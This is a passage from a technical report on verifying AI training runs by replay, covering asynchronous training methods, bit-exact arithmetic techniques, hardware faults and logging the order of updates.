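If A goes first, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1. B's slope at that point is 0.901, so B moves the weight back to 0.0099. If B goes first, the same calculation gives −0.0099. If all later batches follow the average loss, the weight settles within a hundred updates at 1 in the first case and at −1 in the second. The two models have the same loss. If A and B both read before either writes, and both writes count, the weight returns to exactly 0 and stays there, because the slope at the top of the hump is zero. De Sa and colleagues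 mention the risk that unlucky timing can contribute to a run getting stuck on non-convex problems.

Large networks have far more complicated losses. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in such models, taking step A before step B can lead to a different region than taking B before A. Small differences can also grow greatly over a long run, as they did when Jia and colleagues replayed a whole run, even though it used no lock-free updates.

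### The missing entry in the training transcript

Shavit describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings and the data, which is a fair description of a synchronous run. The training transcript that Shavit proposes accordingly has no entry for the schedule, and the fuller checkpoints that Xia and colleagues require leave it out too. For a lock-free segment that runs from checkpoint a to checkpoint b, the equation becomes

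$$S_b = F(S_a,\ x_{a+1}, \dots, x_b,\ s)$$

where s is the schedule. The auditor has everything on the right-hand side except s. A replay on the same machine has a schedule of its own and will in general end at different weights.

In a lock-free run, even a single update may be impossible to repeat, because the worker computed its gradient from a copy of the weights that nobody saved. If the worker's read was inconsistent, a checkpoint saved after every update would not contain that copy. Shorter segments therefore do not solve the problem, although they help with rounding errors, which start very small and need time to grow.

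It is also unclear which update counts as step 40,000. Niu and colleagues number updates by when they change the weights. Mania and colleagues number them by when a core picks its training example, because under the first numbering quick examples tend to come early, which distorts the statistics. *Improved asynchronous parallel optimization analysis for stochastic incremental methods* (2018) numbers them by when a core finishes reading. All three numberings are reasonable, but in a lock-free run they can put the same updates in different orders. A transcript that lists "ordered data batches" would have to specify which order it uses.

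Checkpoints raise a similar difficulty. If a trainer copies the weights while the workers are running, the copy may be an inconsistent read, and it omits any gradients that workers have computed but not yet written. Mania and colleagues similarly call the intermediate weights in their analysis "fake" because memory may never have held them, and only the first and last are sure to be real. A trainer can get a definite state by letting all the workers finish before saving. Niu and colleagues describe such a pause as a simple way to lower the learning rate between rounds of training. With a checkpoint at each pause, the auditor knows exactly where every segment starts and ends, but still doesn't know the schedule in between.

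Without the schedule, a mismatch is no longer good evidence of cheating. Suppose a trainer reports two updates from w = 1 and hands over a checkpoint with w = 0.90. The auditor replays them and gets 0.81. One worker's write may have erased the other's, or the trainer may have skipped an update to save computation. Either would give exactly 0.90, so the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone which happened. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the auditor could reject a skipped update because an honest run had only one possible result.

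Requiring atomic additions would remove this excuse, since neither honest schedule would then give 0.90, but the auditor would still have to accept both 0.80 and 0.81. More generally, the trainer's claim weakens from "these inputs lead to these weights" to "some schedule leads from these inputs to these weights". A dishonest trainer can cheat undetected more easily when honest schedules can produce more results.

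Fixing the random seeds does not make the run reproducible, because the schedule depends on things that no seed controls, such as how long a core waits for memory and when the operating system interrupts it. De Sa and colleagues model two sources of randomness, the samples and the delays, and note that the delays may be correlated with one another. Mania and colleagues likewise need a separate variable for "system randomness", because the sampled examples do not fully determine the final weights.

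Timing can even affect which examples the workers use. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* analyses an algorithm in which workers share a counter and stop when it reaches a set total, so a faster worker performs more of the iterations. If each worker draws its examples from its own seeded generator, a change in relative speed changes how far each gets through its sequence, and therefore which examples the model is trained on.

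Even a synchronous run needs more than a fixed seed to be exactly replayable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that an outsider can repeat any step on a single ordinary machine and get the same bits. The same seed gives different random numbers on different kinds of chip, so they made each number depend only on the seed and a position in a fixed sequence. They kept the training text in the same order however many machines shared the work. They also fixed the order in which the chips add numbers, both within a chip and across the cluster, so that rounding would not vary. They could choose all these orders before the run began, but in a lock-free run the order of reads and writes emerges only while the workers are running. Imposing an order in advance would make some workers wait for others, and Niu and colleagues removed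 the locks to avoid that waiting.

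## Where asynchronous training is used today

Most large models are trained synchronously, so the missing update schedule is not yet an obstacle to auditing the biggest pretraining runs. But asynchronous methods are coming back in other forms, which vary widely in how nondeterministic they are.

### From parameter servers to synchronous training

In the 2010s, many teams trained neural networks with a parameter server, a machine that holds the shared weights, applies workers' gradients in order of arrival and sends back the new weights. *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (You, Buluç and Demmel, 2017) explains that these systems were asynchronous because cloud networks were slow and training had to survive machine failures. The paper compares several versions of one training algorithm on faster hardware. In the original version, workers took turns in a fixed order.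 Serving them in order of arrival was not significantly faster, but removing the lock, as Hogwild! does, was much faster. A synchronous version tied for the best performance and was also deterministic. It combined the workers' results in a tree of partial sums, so the time for this step grew only with the logarithm of the number of workers. Synchronous methods are now the de facto standard (Begunov and Tyurin, *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?*, 2026).

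### What timing can change

An asynchronous run can still be repeatable. If every gradient arrives exactly one update late, the delay is part of the declared procedure, and the same inputs produce the same weights, apart from rounding. If the delay depends on the speed of the machines and the network, a replay needs a log of what happened, and lock-free writes that were not recorded cannot be replayed.

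| Form of asynchrony | What timing decides | Is the run repeatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-free writes to shared weights | Which updates each worker saw, weight by weight | No, unless the trainer recorded individual reads and writes |
| Pipeline with a fixed delay | Nothing | Yes, in principle |
| Replicas that exchange updates at intervals | Which replicas join each exchange, and how far each has got | Only with a log of the exchanges |
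| Reinforcement learning with generation running ahead | Which generated answers enter each batch, and which version of the model wrote them | Only with a log of the batches |

### Lock-free writes to shared weights

There is no public evidence that any frontier pretraining run has used lock-free writes to shared weights. Leading developers publish little about their training systems, so this does not rule out private use, but what they have published suggests that they train synchronously. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes current language-model pretraining as heavily reliant on running the same program on every chip and synchronising at every step. Large clusters are also poorly suited to lock-free writes, because their chips have no shared memory and exchange data over a network.

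Research on lock-free training continues but is mainly theoretical. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* leaves the lock-free setting and tests on large language models to future work. *Stochastic convergence of parallel asynchronous adaptive first-order methods* (2026) compares the conditions under which Hogwild! and its descendants provably converge.

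Recommendation models suit these methods better because they are sparse. Like the Netflix model in the Hogwild! experiments, they use only a few rows of a large table of users, products or advertisements in each batch. *NestPipe* (2026), a system for training recommendation models on more than 1,500 chips, lists asynchronous training among the existing approaches. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes Google advertising models whose tables are stored on parameter servers. But a parameter server can apply updates with or without locks, so using one does not by itself show that a run was lock-free.

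Even here, designers can get much of the speed of asynchronous training and still have a definite result. *FreeScale* (2026) enforces a strict order of writes and reads only on the table rows where batches collide, and lets communication for all other rows proceed asynchronously. The order of operations on different rows does not affect the numbers, so the result can still match that of synchronous training.

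### Pipelines with a fixed delay

Pipeline training splits a model into stages and puts each stage on its own chip or group of chips. A batch passes forward through the stages, and the gradient calculation then passes back through them. In the synchronous version, some stages stand idle while they wait for work. An asynchronous pipeline keeps every stage busy by starting on new data before the earlier gradients have come back, so each gradient arrives after the weights have changed.

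In PipeDream, an early design, each stage updates its weights as soon as it has a gradient. With K stages, the gradient at stage k is K − k updates old, so in a 32-stage pipeline the first stage works with a delay of 31 updates and the last with none. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, call these delays "variable", but they vary between stages and not with the speed of the machines. A later design, PipeDream-2BW, collects gradients over a whole batch before updating, which makes the delay exactly one update at every stage:

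$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_{t-1}(g_{t-1})$$

Here g is the gradient and u is the optimizer's rule for converting a gradient into a weight change. In the one-weight model with loss w²/2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 10, synchronous training gives 9, 8.1 and 7.29. With a one-step delay, the weight stays at 10 for the first step because no gradient is ready, then moves to 9, 8 and 7.1. This sequence differs from the synchronous one but is the same in every run. The checkpoint just has to include the gradient that is waiting to be applied.

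Zmushko and colleagues tested whether the delay harms the model, and found that the answer depends mostly on the optimizer. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did badly, while Muon, a newer optimizer, lost little. They also tried a correction. When a late gradient arrives, the trainer can work out what the previous update should have been, and adds the difference between that and the update actually made. The final losses on held-out text were:

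| Model size | Optimizer | Synchronous | One step late | One step late, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million weights | AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| 360 million weights | Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| 10 billion weights | Muon | 1.906 | 1.911 | 1.906 |

The largest model was trained on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Zmushko and colleagues believe it is the first asynchronous pipeline run of that size to lose no quality, and they leave runs of trillions of tokens to future work. Fixed-delay pipelines are therefore a plausible but not yet proven option for large runs.

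The longer delays of the original PipeDream are harder to tolerate. Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, found that splitting the same model into more stages could slow its learning by a factor of 5.81. They attribute this to Adam scaling the step for each weight separately, which works poorly when the steepest directions of the loss each involve many weights. Updates then swing back and forth, and a late one may push the weights in the wrong direction. Their remedy, basis rotation, computes the update in rotated coordinates aligned with the steep directions.

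A model of 95 million weights trained with basis rotation needed 1.27 times as many steps to reach a target loss with 32 stages as with one. The best earlier method needed 4.24 times as many. At 3 billion weights, basis rotation reached the same loss in 81.7% fewer steps than the best asynchronous alternative, but that comparison doesn't show whether it would beat synchronous training at that size.

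### Replicas that exchange updates at intervals

Another approach gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model to train separately for a while. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each copy takes a set number of steps on its own share of the data. Their changes are then combined, and every copy continues from the merged weights. This greatly reduces network traffic, but the original method is synchronous because every copy waits for the slowest before the merge.

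Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, removes that wait. A central program waits until a minimum number of copies have reported, then allows a short grace period for others. It leaves out any copy still missing and merges the rest, counting those that have processed more text more heavily. Suppose three copies start with a weight of 10 and reach 9, 8 and 7. With plain averaging, the merged weight is 8 if all three report in time and 8.5 if the third is late. The length of the grace period depends on measured computing and network speeds. Timing also determines how many steps each copy has taken by the merge and at which step it receives the merged weights.

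The main benefit is resilience. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that in simulations of such a cluster, a single synchronous run spent 88% of its chip time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With 16 separate copies, the figure was 99%. At 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 86%. The real experiments behind these simulations used on the order of a thousand chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one of the models, with 12 billion weights, trained across four US regions and matched training in a single data centre on standard benchmarks.

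The DeepMind team ran its failure tests from "tapes" of events it generated beforehand. It says determinism and reproducibility are important for debugging and resilience. Developers therefore have their own reasons to make such runs repeatable, which could make them more willing to accept an auditor's request for a log.

*ASYNCMESH* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) combines a pipeline with replicas and runs both asynchronously. The replicas average a random 5% of their weights at each step and continue training while the data is in transit, so the average is several steps out of date when it arrives. Each replica corrects for this by adding an estimate of how far its weights normally move in that time. On a collection of Wikipedia text, synchronous training reached a perplexity of 21.23, while asynchronous averaging reached 24.80 without the correction and 21.14 with it. Perplexity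 measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better.

The largest model that Ajanthan and colleagues trained with AsyncMesh had 1 billion weights and reached a final perplexity of 19.53, against 19.62 for the synchronous version. The pipeline delay in AsyncMesh is constant at each stage, but the averaging delay depends on network bandwidth and the amount of data to send. The researchers set the averaging delay at ten steps in their main tests. On a real long-distance network, the delay could change during the run, and a replay would need a record of when each average took effect.

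### Reinforcement learning with generation running ahead

Asynchronous training is most widely used in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a language model generates answers to problems and a grader scores them. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the answers takes 50% to 80% of the time in each step. The longest answers can be more than ten times the median length, so a synchronous system leaves most of its chips idle while a few answers finish. In an asynchronous system, the chips that generate answers keep working with an older copy of the model while a separate learner updates the weights.

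Only the learner changes the weights, so workers cannot overwrite each other's updates. The data can still be stale, because an answer written by version 7 of the model may be used to train version 10. The learner takes its steps in sequence, and they fit the equation $S_i = T(S_{i-1}, x_i)$ as long as the batch $x_i$, whose contents depend on timing, includes the answers and the information about their origin that the learner requires.

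DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the model running at once. Each answer comes entirely from one version, so long answers continue under the old version when a new one appears. The trainer sets a limit on how old that version may be. The learner starts on a batch as soon as enough answers are ready, so the delay can vary within that limit, and a slow answer can land in a later batch on one run than on another.

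*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets no limit on staleness. Each group of generating chips fetches the newest weights whenever it finishes its work, so an answer's staleness depends only on how long it took to write and how quickly the learner was updating the weights. To keep staleness low, the system moves slow answers onto a few machines and frees the rest to fetch new weights.

| | DORA | Laminar |
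|---|---|---|
| Staleness in model versions | At most 3 in the test of learning quality | Typically under 3, at most 4 |
| Largest model | 560 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
| Largest cluster | 4,096 chips | 1,024 chips |
| Largest gain in overall training speed over a synchronous system | 2.12 times | About 5.5 times |

The speed gains come from tests on different models and clusters, against different synchronous systems, so they do not show that Laminar is faster than DORA. The staleness figures would also be larger if they counted individual updates instead of versions. In the main speed tests by Sheng and colleagues, the learner made 16 updates per version, so an answer four versions old could be about 64 updates behind.

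Meituan used DORA to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with 560 billion weights. In a smaller test over 100 steps, Hu and colleagues found that DORA's rewards closely followed those of synchronous training. Auditors of current models are thus much more likely to find asynchrony in reinforcement learning than lock-free writes in pretraining.

Other systems interrupt unfinished answers to load new weights, then continue the same answers with the new weights. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) record which version of the weights produced each token and the probability it gave that token. The learner uses these probabilities to adjust for the age of the data. Training this way therefore already produces part of the record an auditor would want.

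Li and colleagues divide staleness into the model versions that pass while the model writes an answer and those that pass while the finished answer waits for the learner. An answer written by version 10, finished when the learner has reached version 12, and used at version 15 has a staleness of 2 + 3 = 5. In their tests, allowing more staleness slowed early learning. Their method discards some of the stalest answers when too many are waiting, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less chip time. Discarding answers this way also means that the load on the cluster affects which answers the model learns from.

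### Whether asynchrony is worth it

Begunov and Tyurin argue that, for ordinary gradient training, synchronous methods can be almost as fast as the best asynchronous ones. At each step, the trainer can wait for only the fastest m of n workers, average their gradients and discard any that arrive later. Suppose three workers need one second per gradient and a fourth needs ten. In ten seconds, waiting for all four yields 4 gradients, waiting for the fastest three yields 30, and a fully asynchronous system yields 31.

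In general, the time to reach a point where the gradient is small is proportional to

$$\min_{m}\ \tau_m \max\left(1,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\tau_m$ is the time that the m-th fastest worker needs, σ² measures the noise in the gradients and ε is the target for the average squared size of the gradient. Adding workers averages out noise, so the run needs fewer updates, but each update has to wait for a slower worker. With the best choice of m, Begunov and Tyurin prove that the time is within a factor proportional to log(n + 1) of the best that any asynchronous method can guarantee.

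That factor can matter. If the first of 10,000 workers takes one second per gradient, the second takes two, and so on, an asynchronous system collects nearly ten gradients a second, while a synchronous system that waits for the m fastest workers collects one a second for any m. But workers in a cluster of identical chips differ far less in speed. In their small experiments, synchronous training of an image classifier took at most 1.45 times as long as asynchronous training, and the two took similar amounts of time for a small language model on real hardware.

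The proof assumes a smooth loss, gradients that are correct on average with limited noise, and workers that all draw on the same data. Worker speeds may be fixed or vary randomly without extreme delays. The result also holds when some workers are idle, even if which ones changes over time, as long as fewer than 40% are idle at any moment. Begunov and Tyurin accept that asynchronous methods may still be needed when speeds change abruptly, when delays vary widely, or when each worker holds different data.

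This argument applies most directly to workers that each compute gradients for a whole model. It does not cover idle time between pipeline stages or the wait for long answers in reinforcement learning. It also assumes that delays in the system itself are negligible, so it leaves out the time a synchronous cluster loses reorganising after a failure, which is the main delay that Decoupled DiLoCo avoids. The case for asynchrony looks weak for pretraining in one reliable data centre, but stronger for reinforcement learning and for clusters that are very large or far apart.

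Waiting for the fastest m workers also slightly complicates an audit. Which workers finish first depends on timing, so the trainer has to log whose gradients went into each update. Some ordinary synchronous runs need a similar record. Google's Gemini team has described a method that continues training with fewer chips after a failure, using a smaller batch until the missing chips return. An auditor replaying such a run has to shrink the same batches at the same steps.

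## Getting identical arithmetic on replay

Even in a synchronous run, where the order of updates is known, an auditor can load the right checkpoint, process the right batches and still end with slightly different weights because of rounding. Engineers have found several ways to deal with this, with widely varying overhead.

### Why the order of addition matters

Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, and the next one down is 65,472. A result that falls between two such numbers has to be rounded to one of them, so the grouping of a sum can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, illustrate this by adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16:

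$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line, the bracket should equal −65,503. FP16 cannot represent this number, so the result rounds to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative.

Matrix multiplication computes each output by adding up a long list of products, and chips differ in how they do this. Nvidia's chips use special units called Tensor Cores. Badash and colleagues found that the Tensor Cores in Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the first eight products in a group of 16 to the running total, then the other eight. Those in the later Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision.

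Software also affects the order. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a chip, divides a large multiplication into pieces that suit the number of processing units available. Some kernels also base the division on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the apparent randomness in language-model answers to this dependence on batch size. The same prompt could give different results depending on how many other prompts the chip was processing.

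Other sums combine results from different chips, in an order that depends on the cluster's size and communication software. In some standard kernels and communication routines, the order also depends on which parallel thread finishes first, so the same machine can get different results when it repeats a computation.

### Repeatable on one machine, identical across machines

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one gives the same bits on different hardware, such as an Nvidia chip and an ordinary processor. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but it doesn't make results reproducible across different hardware.

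An auditor with the same equipment as the trainer only needs the computation to be deterministic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports inference tests in which outputs were identical whenever the chip model, software, number format and number of chips sharing each matrix were the same, even on different physical cards. Those tests did not cover the gradients and weight updates that training adds.

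Training, too, can be made deterministic with little slowdown. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal for cryptographic proofs of training. They chose a deterministic version of each operation separately instead of switching on the software's general deterministic mode. Training steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the extra time went on computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, because parallel threads had to add their results in a set order.

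Larger runs often use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across chips and must add partial results in every layer. For messages above 128 MB, the fastest communication method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested was not deterministic. Two other settings were deterministic, but they lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth.

Training would slow by much less than that, because chips can calculate while they communicate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per step, or very little if communication overlaps well with calculation. They have not measured this in a complete run. They propose writing a communication kernel for the fixed layout of eight chips in one machine, which they expect could remove most of the loss.

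Matching the trainer's equipment is harder when the auditor is a rival state or has far fewer chips. The remaining methods are meant to make different machines produce identical results.

### Recording how numbers rounded

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64 bits and round each layer's output to 32. Differences between chips start in the last few bits, so rounding usually removes them.

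Rounding fails to make the two results identical when they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log.

Copying the trainer's rounding direction for every result would create new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the result is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

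With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs were the larger burden, at 18 to 105 MB per step after efficient encoding. At 91 MB per step, the 100-epoch ResNet-50 run would produce about 7 TB of logs. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so almost all of the logged data was unnecessary, but nobody knew in advance which entries would matter.

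A dishonest trainer who knows which chip the auditor will use could also use the log to choose the rounding direction for each value that the two chips round differently. With n such values, there are 2^n possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, because all of those models still come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis, and training on more than one chip, to future work.

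### One order for every machine

RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, avoids the log by making every machine follow the same arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B. It adds numbers in one fixed order on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and it also removes several less obvious differences:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c in one instruction and round once. Others multiply, round, add and round again. RepOps always uses two separate operations.
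- Apple chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while other chips keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.
- An ordinary processor divides by a number directly, while Nvidia's software may multiply by its reciprocal, which can change the last bit. When averaging gradients, the system always multiplies by a reciprocal that it has calculated in advance.

These rules make single operations agree, but an auditor with one chip also has to copy the additions that took place across the cluster. Open-1B was trained on 48 H100s in six machines. For one training step, the replay program works through each chip's share of the batch in turn. It adds the gradients from the eight chips in a machine in numerical order. It then combines the totals from the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did:

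$$\big((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\big) + (g_5 + g_6)$$

Gensyn released the training data, the code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps of the 80,957-step run. To check a step between checkpoints, an auditor has to replay the run from the previous checkpoint. The trainers also hashed the training state at every step, so the auditor can compare each replayed step's hash with the original. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the trainers confirmed each restart by comparing hashes for the repeated steps.

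The replay program runs on consumer hardware, but slowly. At the speed of one of the original H100s, a typical step would take about 15 minutes and the whole run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check some of the steps.

The trainer pays a high price too. To measure it, they compared RepOps with PyTorch, the standard training software, on the same model and with hashing switched off:

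| Machines, with eight chips each | PyTorch, 16-bit (tokens per second) | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, mostly 8-bit (as in Open-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one machine, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as RepOps with 16-bit numbers, and 6.8 times as fast as the RepOps version used for Open-1B. On six machines, PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast as the Open-1B version, partly because the cluster's slow network delayed PyTorch more than RepOps. Hashing added about six seconds per step, in a run where a typical step took 28 seconds. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that added time by computing the hashes on the chips.

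Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and processed 400 billion tokens, so it shows that full replay is possible for a real, if small, language model. A fivefold slowdown would be prohibitive for a frontier run, but it comes from making results agree across very different kinds of hardware. An auditor with chips like the trainer's doesn't need that agreement.

### Reproducing a chip's arithmetic in software

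With Hawkeye, the trainer changes nothing. The auditor instead uses an ordinary processor to imitate the trainer's chip, including its rounding.

Nvidia does not fully document how its Tensor Cores add, so Badash and colleagues worked it out using specially chosen inputs. To find out which products a chip adds together first, they made some products large values that cancel out, such as 2^20 and −2^20, and made the rest tiny. The tiny values survive if the chip cancels the large ones before adding the others, but it loses any tiny value it adds while a large one is still in the total. Similar tests showed how many bits the chip keeps and that it cuts off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

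Their simulators matched the chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but they are slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple processor, depending on the number format and the chip being simulated. A data-centre chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about a third of a millisecond, so the simulation is more than 100,000 times slower.

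That rules out replaying whole training steps this way, but a referee who has narrowed a dispute to one matrix multiplication could still use it. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulators into a complete model. Supporting attention, convolution (an operation common in image models) and chips from other makers will take further work. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports a software emulation of language models that reproduces results from several types of Nvidia chip. It works only if the original software did not use atomic operations, whose order can depend on timing.

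### Sums that do not depend on order

A different solution is to make the order irrelevant. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes Unimatch, a system that does this for reinforcement learning.

The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them both calculate the probability of each token, and the training method assumes they agree when they use the same weights. They usually don't, because each divides the calculation in the way that works best for it. Zhu and colleagues found that the typical discrepancy was 65–96% as large as the change one training step makes to a token's probability. Making both add numbers in the same order removes the discrepancy, but can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

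Unimatch uses two techniques instead. Where possible, it divides a matrix multiplication so that each chip calculates complete outputs, which the system can collect without adding anything across chips. Where it must combine partial sums, it first converts them to integers on a common scale. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so 65,504, −65,504 and 1 sum to 1 in any order. The system must choose the scale before all the values exist, and make it fine enough to preserve their precision.

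In tests on two models with 30 billion and 35 billion weights, Unimatch took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long per step as the unmodified software. Zhu and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 300 steps with and without Unimatch. The model trained without it peaked at 34.3% on a mathematics competition and fell to 2.2% by the end, while the model trained with it kept improving. There was only one run of each kind, so this is weak evidence about how often such collapses happen, but it gives developers a reason besides auditing to want identical arithmetic.

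This appeals to an auditor because the replay could divide the work differently from the original run, with almost no overhead for the trainer. Zhu and colleagues show that probabilities match, but a replay of training must also reproduce gradients and weight updates. Other work suggests that similar methods can reproduce these too. Open-1B uses integer totals in most of its matrix multiplications, including those for gradients, and sums some attention gradients in a fixed-point format, which behaves like integers. *CertiSum* (2026) describes bitwise-identical training across hardware platforms and ways of dividing the work, using MXFP4, a format with 4-bit numbers.

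### Bitwise comparison as a debugging tool

Identical arithmetic also helps developers find bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system used at ByteDance. In one run on about a thousand chips, abnormal gradients triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days on experiments without finding the cause, which was a timing error in one kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of a table. When the loss first differed from that of a correct run, the difference was only about 0.00001.

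OpGuard records a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each major operation. It compares the fingerprints from two runs in order and reports the first that differ. Engineers have used it to align runs from different versions of their code, and even from different training frameworks, after controlling harmless sources of variation such as random seeds and kernel choices. Over eight months, OpGuard helped diagnose 20 bugs in production and cut the time to find them from days to minutes.

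This is good evidence that bitwise comparison is practical in industrial training, at least between runs that engineers have prepared for it. OpGuard assumes that whoever produced the fingerprints wants to find the error. An auditor would also need commitments and independent replay, but could reuse much of the work developers have already done to control variation.

### When the hardware makes a mistake

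Bit-exact replay also exposes unintended errors such as silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Ageing parts, manufacturing defects and, more rarely, radiation can cause it. Memory has error-correcting codes, but these don't catch mistakes made during a calculation, and they can miss errors that affect three or more bits at once.

Such faults are rare on any one chip but common enough to matter in a large cluster. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite reports of disruptions every one to two weeks during Google's Gemini training and of six incidents in a 54-day run at Meta. These counts include only the faults the companies noticed, so the true numbers may be higher.

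Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models on one chip and deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. In detailed tests on a model with 60 million weights, the loss usually stayed close to normal, but every run with injected faults ended with different weights from the same run without them. They injected faults far more often than large clusters report them, so the tests don't measure how often such faults happen in practice.

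An honest trainer whose chip made such an error would fail a bit-exact audit at that step, because a healthy chip would give a different result. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious updates and recalculating the latest step when one appears. This catches faults that visibly disturb training, but subtler ones would remain in the record. A trainer could find more of these by replaying some steps on other chips before sealing the record, which is possible only if training is deterministic. OpGuard has a separate mode for detecting hardware errors, and it has found more than 21 cases at ByteDance.

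If an auditor excused a few isolated mismatches, a dishonest trainer could falsify that many steps and blame the hardware. This is a serious weakness if the audit is meant to prevent backdoors. Requiring the trainer to find and correct faults before the audit seems safer, though it makes training more expensive.

### What a lock-free run still lacks

All these methods need a defined order of operations, or at least defined inputs for each operation. The auditor uses a rounding log to round the result of a particular calculation, so the auditor and the trainer must perform the same calculation. RepOps fixes the order of every sum before training begins. Hawkeye can reproduce a matrix multiplication only if the auditor has the matrices, and in a lock-free run nobody saved the copy of the weights that each worker read.

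Integer arithmetic would help a little. If workers used atomic additions to add their updates to the shared weights as integers, the arrival order of a given set of updates would not affect the total, even in the last bit. But each update would still depend on the weight values its worker had read, so the earlier example with two workers and one weight could still end at either 0.81 or 0.80.

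## Recording or fixing the order of updates

To decide between 0.81 and 0.80, an auditor needs to know whether worker B read the weight before or after worker A changed it. The trainer can make an asynchronous run replayable by logging the order of reads and writes during the run, or by organising the run to allow only one order. The overhead depends mainly on whether workers read and write the weights as a whole or one at a time.

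### Replaying from a log of updates

Logging is simplest when each worker reads a complete version of the weights and each update takes effect all at once. The log then needs one entry per update, recording which worker made it, which batch it used, which version of the weights the worker had read, and where the update came in the order of writes.

Suppose three workers train the one-weight model with loss w²/2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1 (version 0). Every batch gives the slope w. The trainer logs the first four columns of this table, and the auditor calculates the last two:

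| Place in write order | Worker | Batch | Version read | Gradient | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 17 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | B | 18 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 4 | C | 19 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Worker C was slow, so its gradient had a staleness of three. An auditor who ignored the log and processed the four batches one after another would get 0.6561 and wrongly reject the run. With the log, the auditor computes each gradient at the parameter version the worker had read, then applies the updates in the order they were written. If the trainer used Adam, the auditor also updates Adam's running averages in that order.

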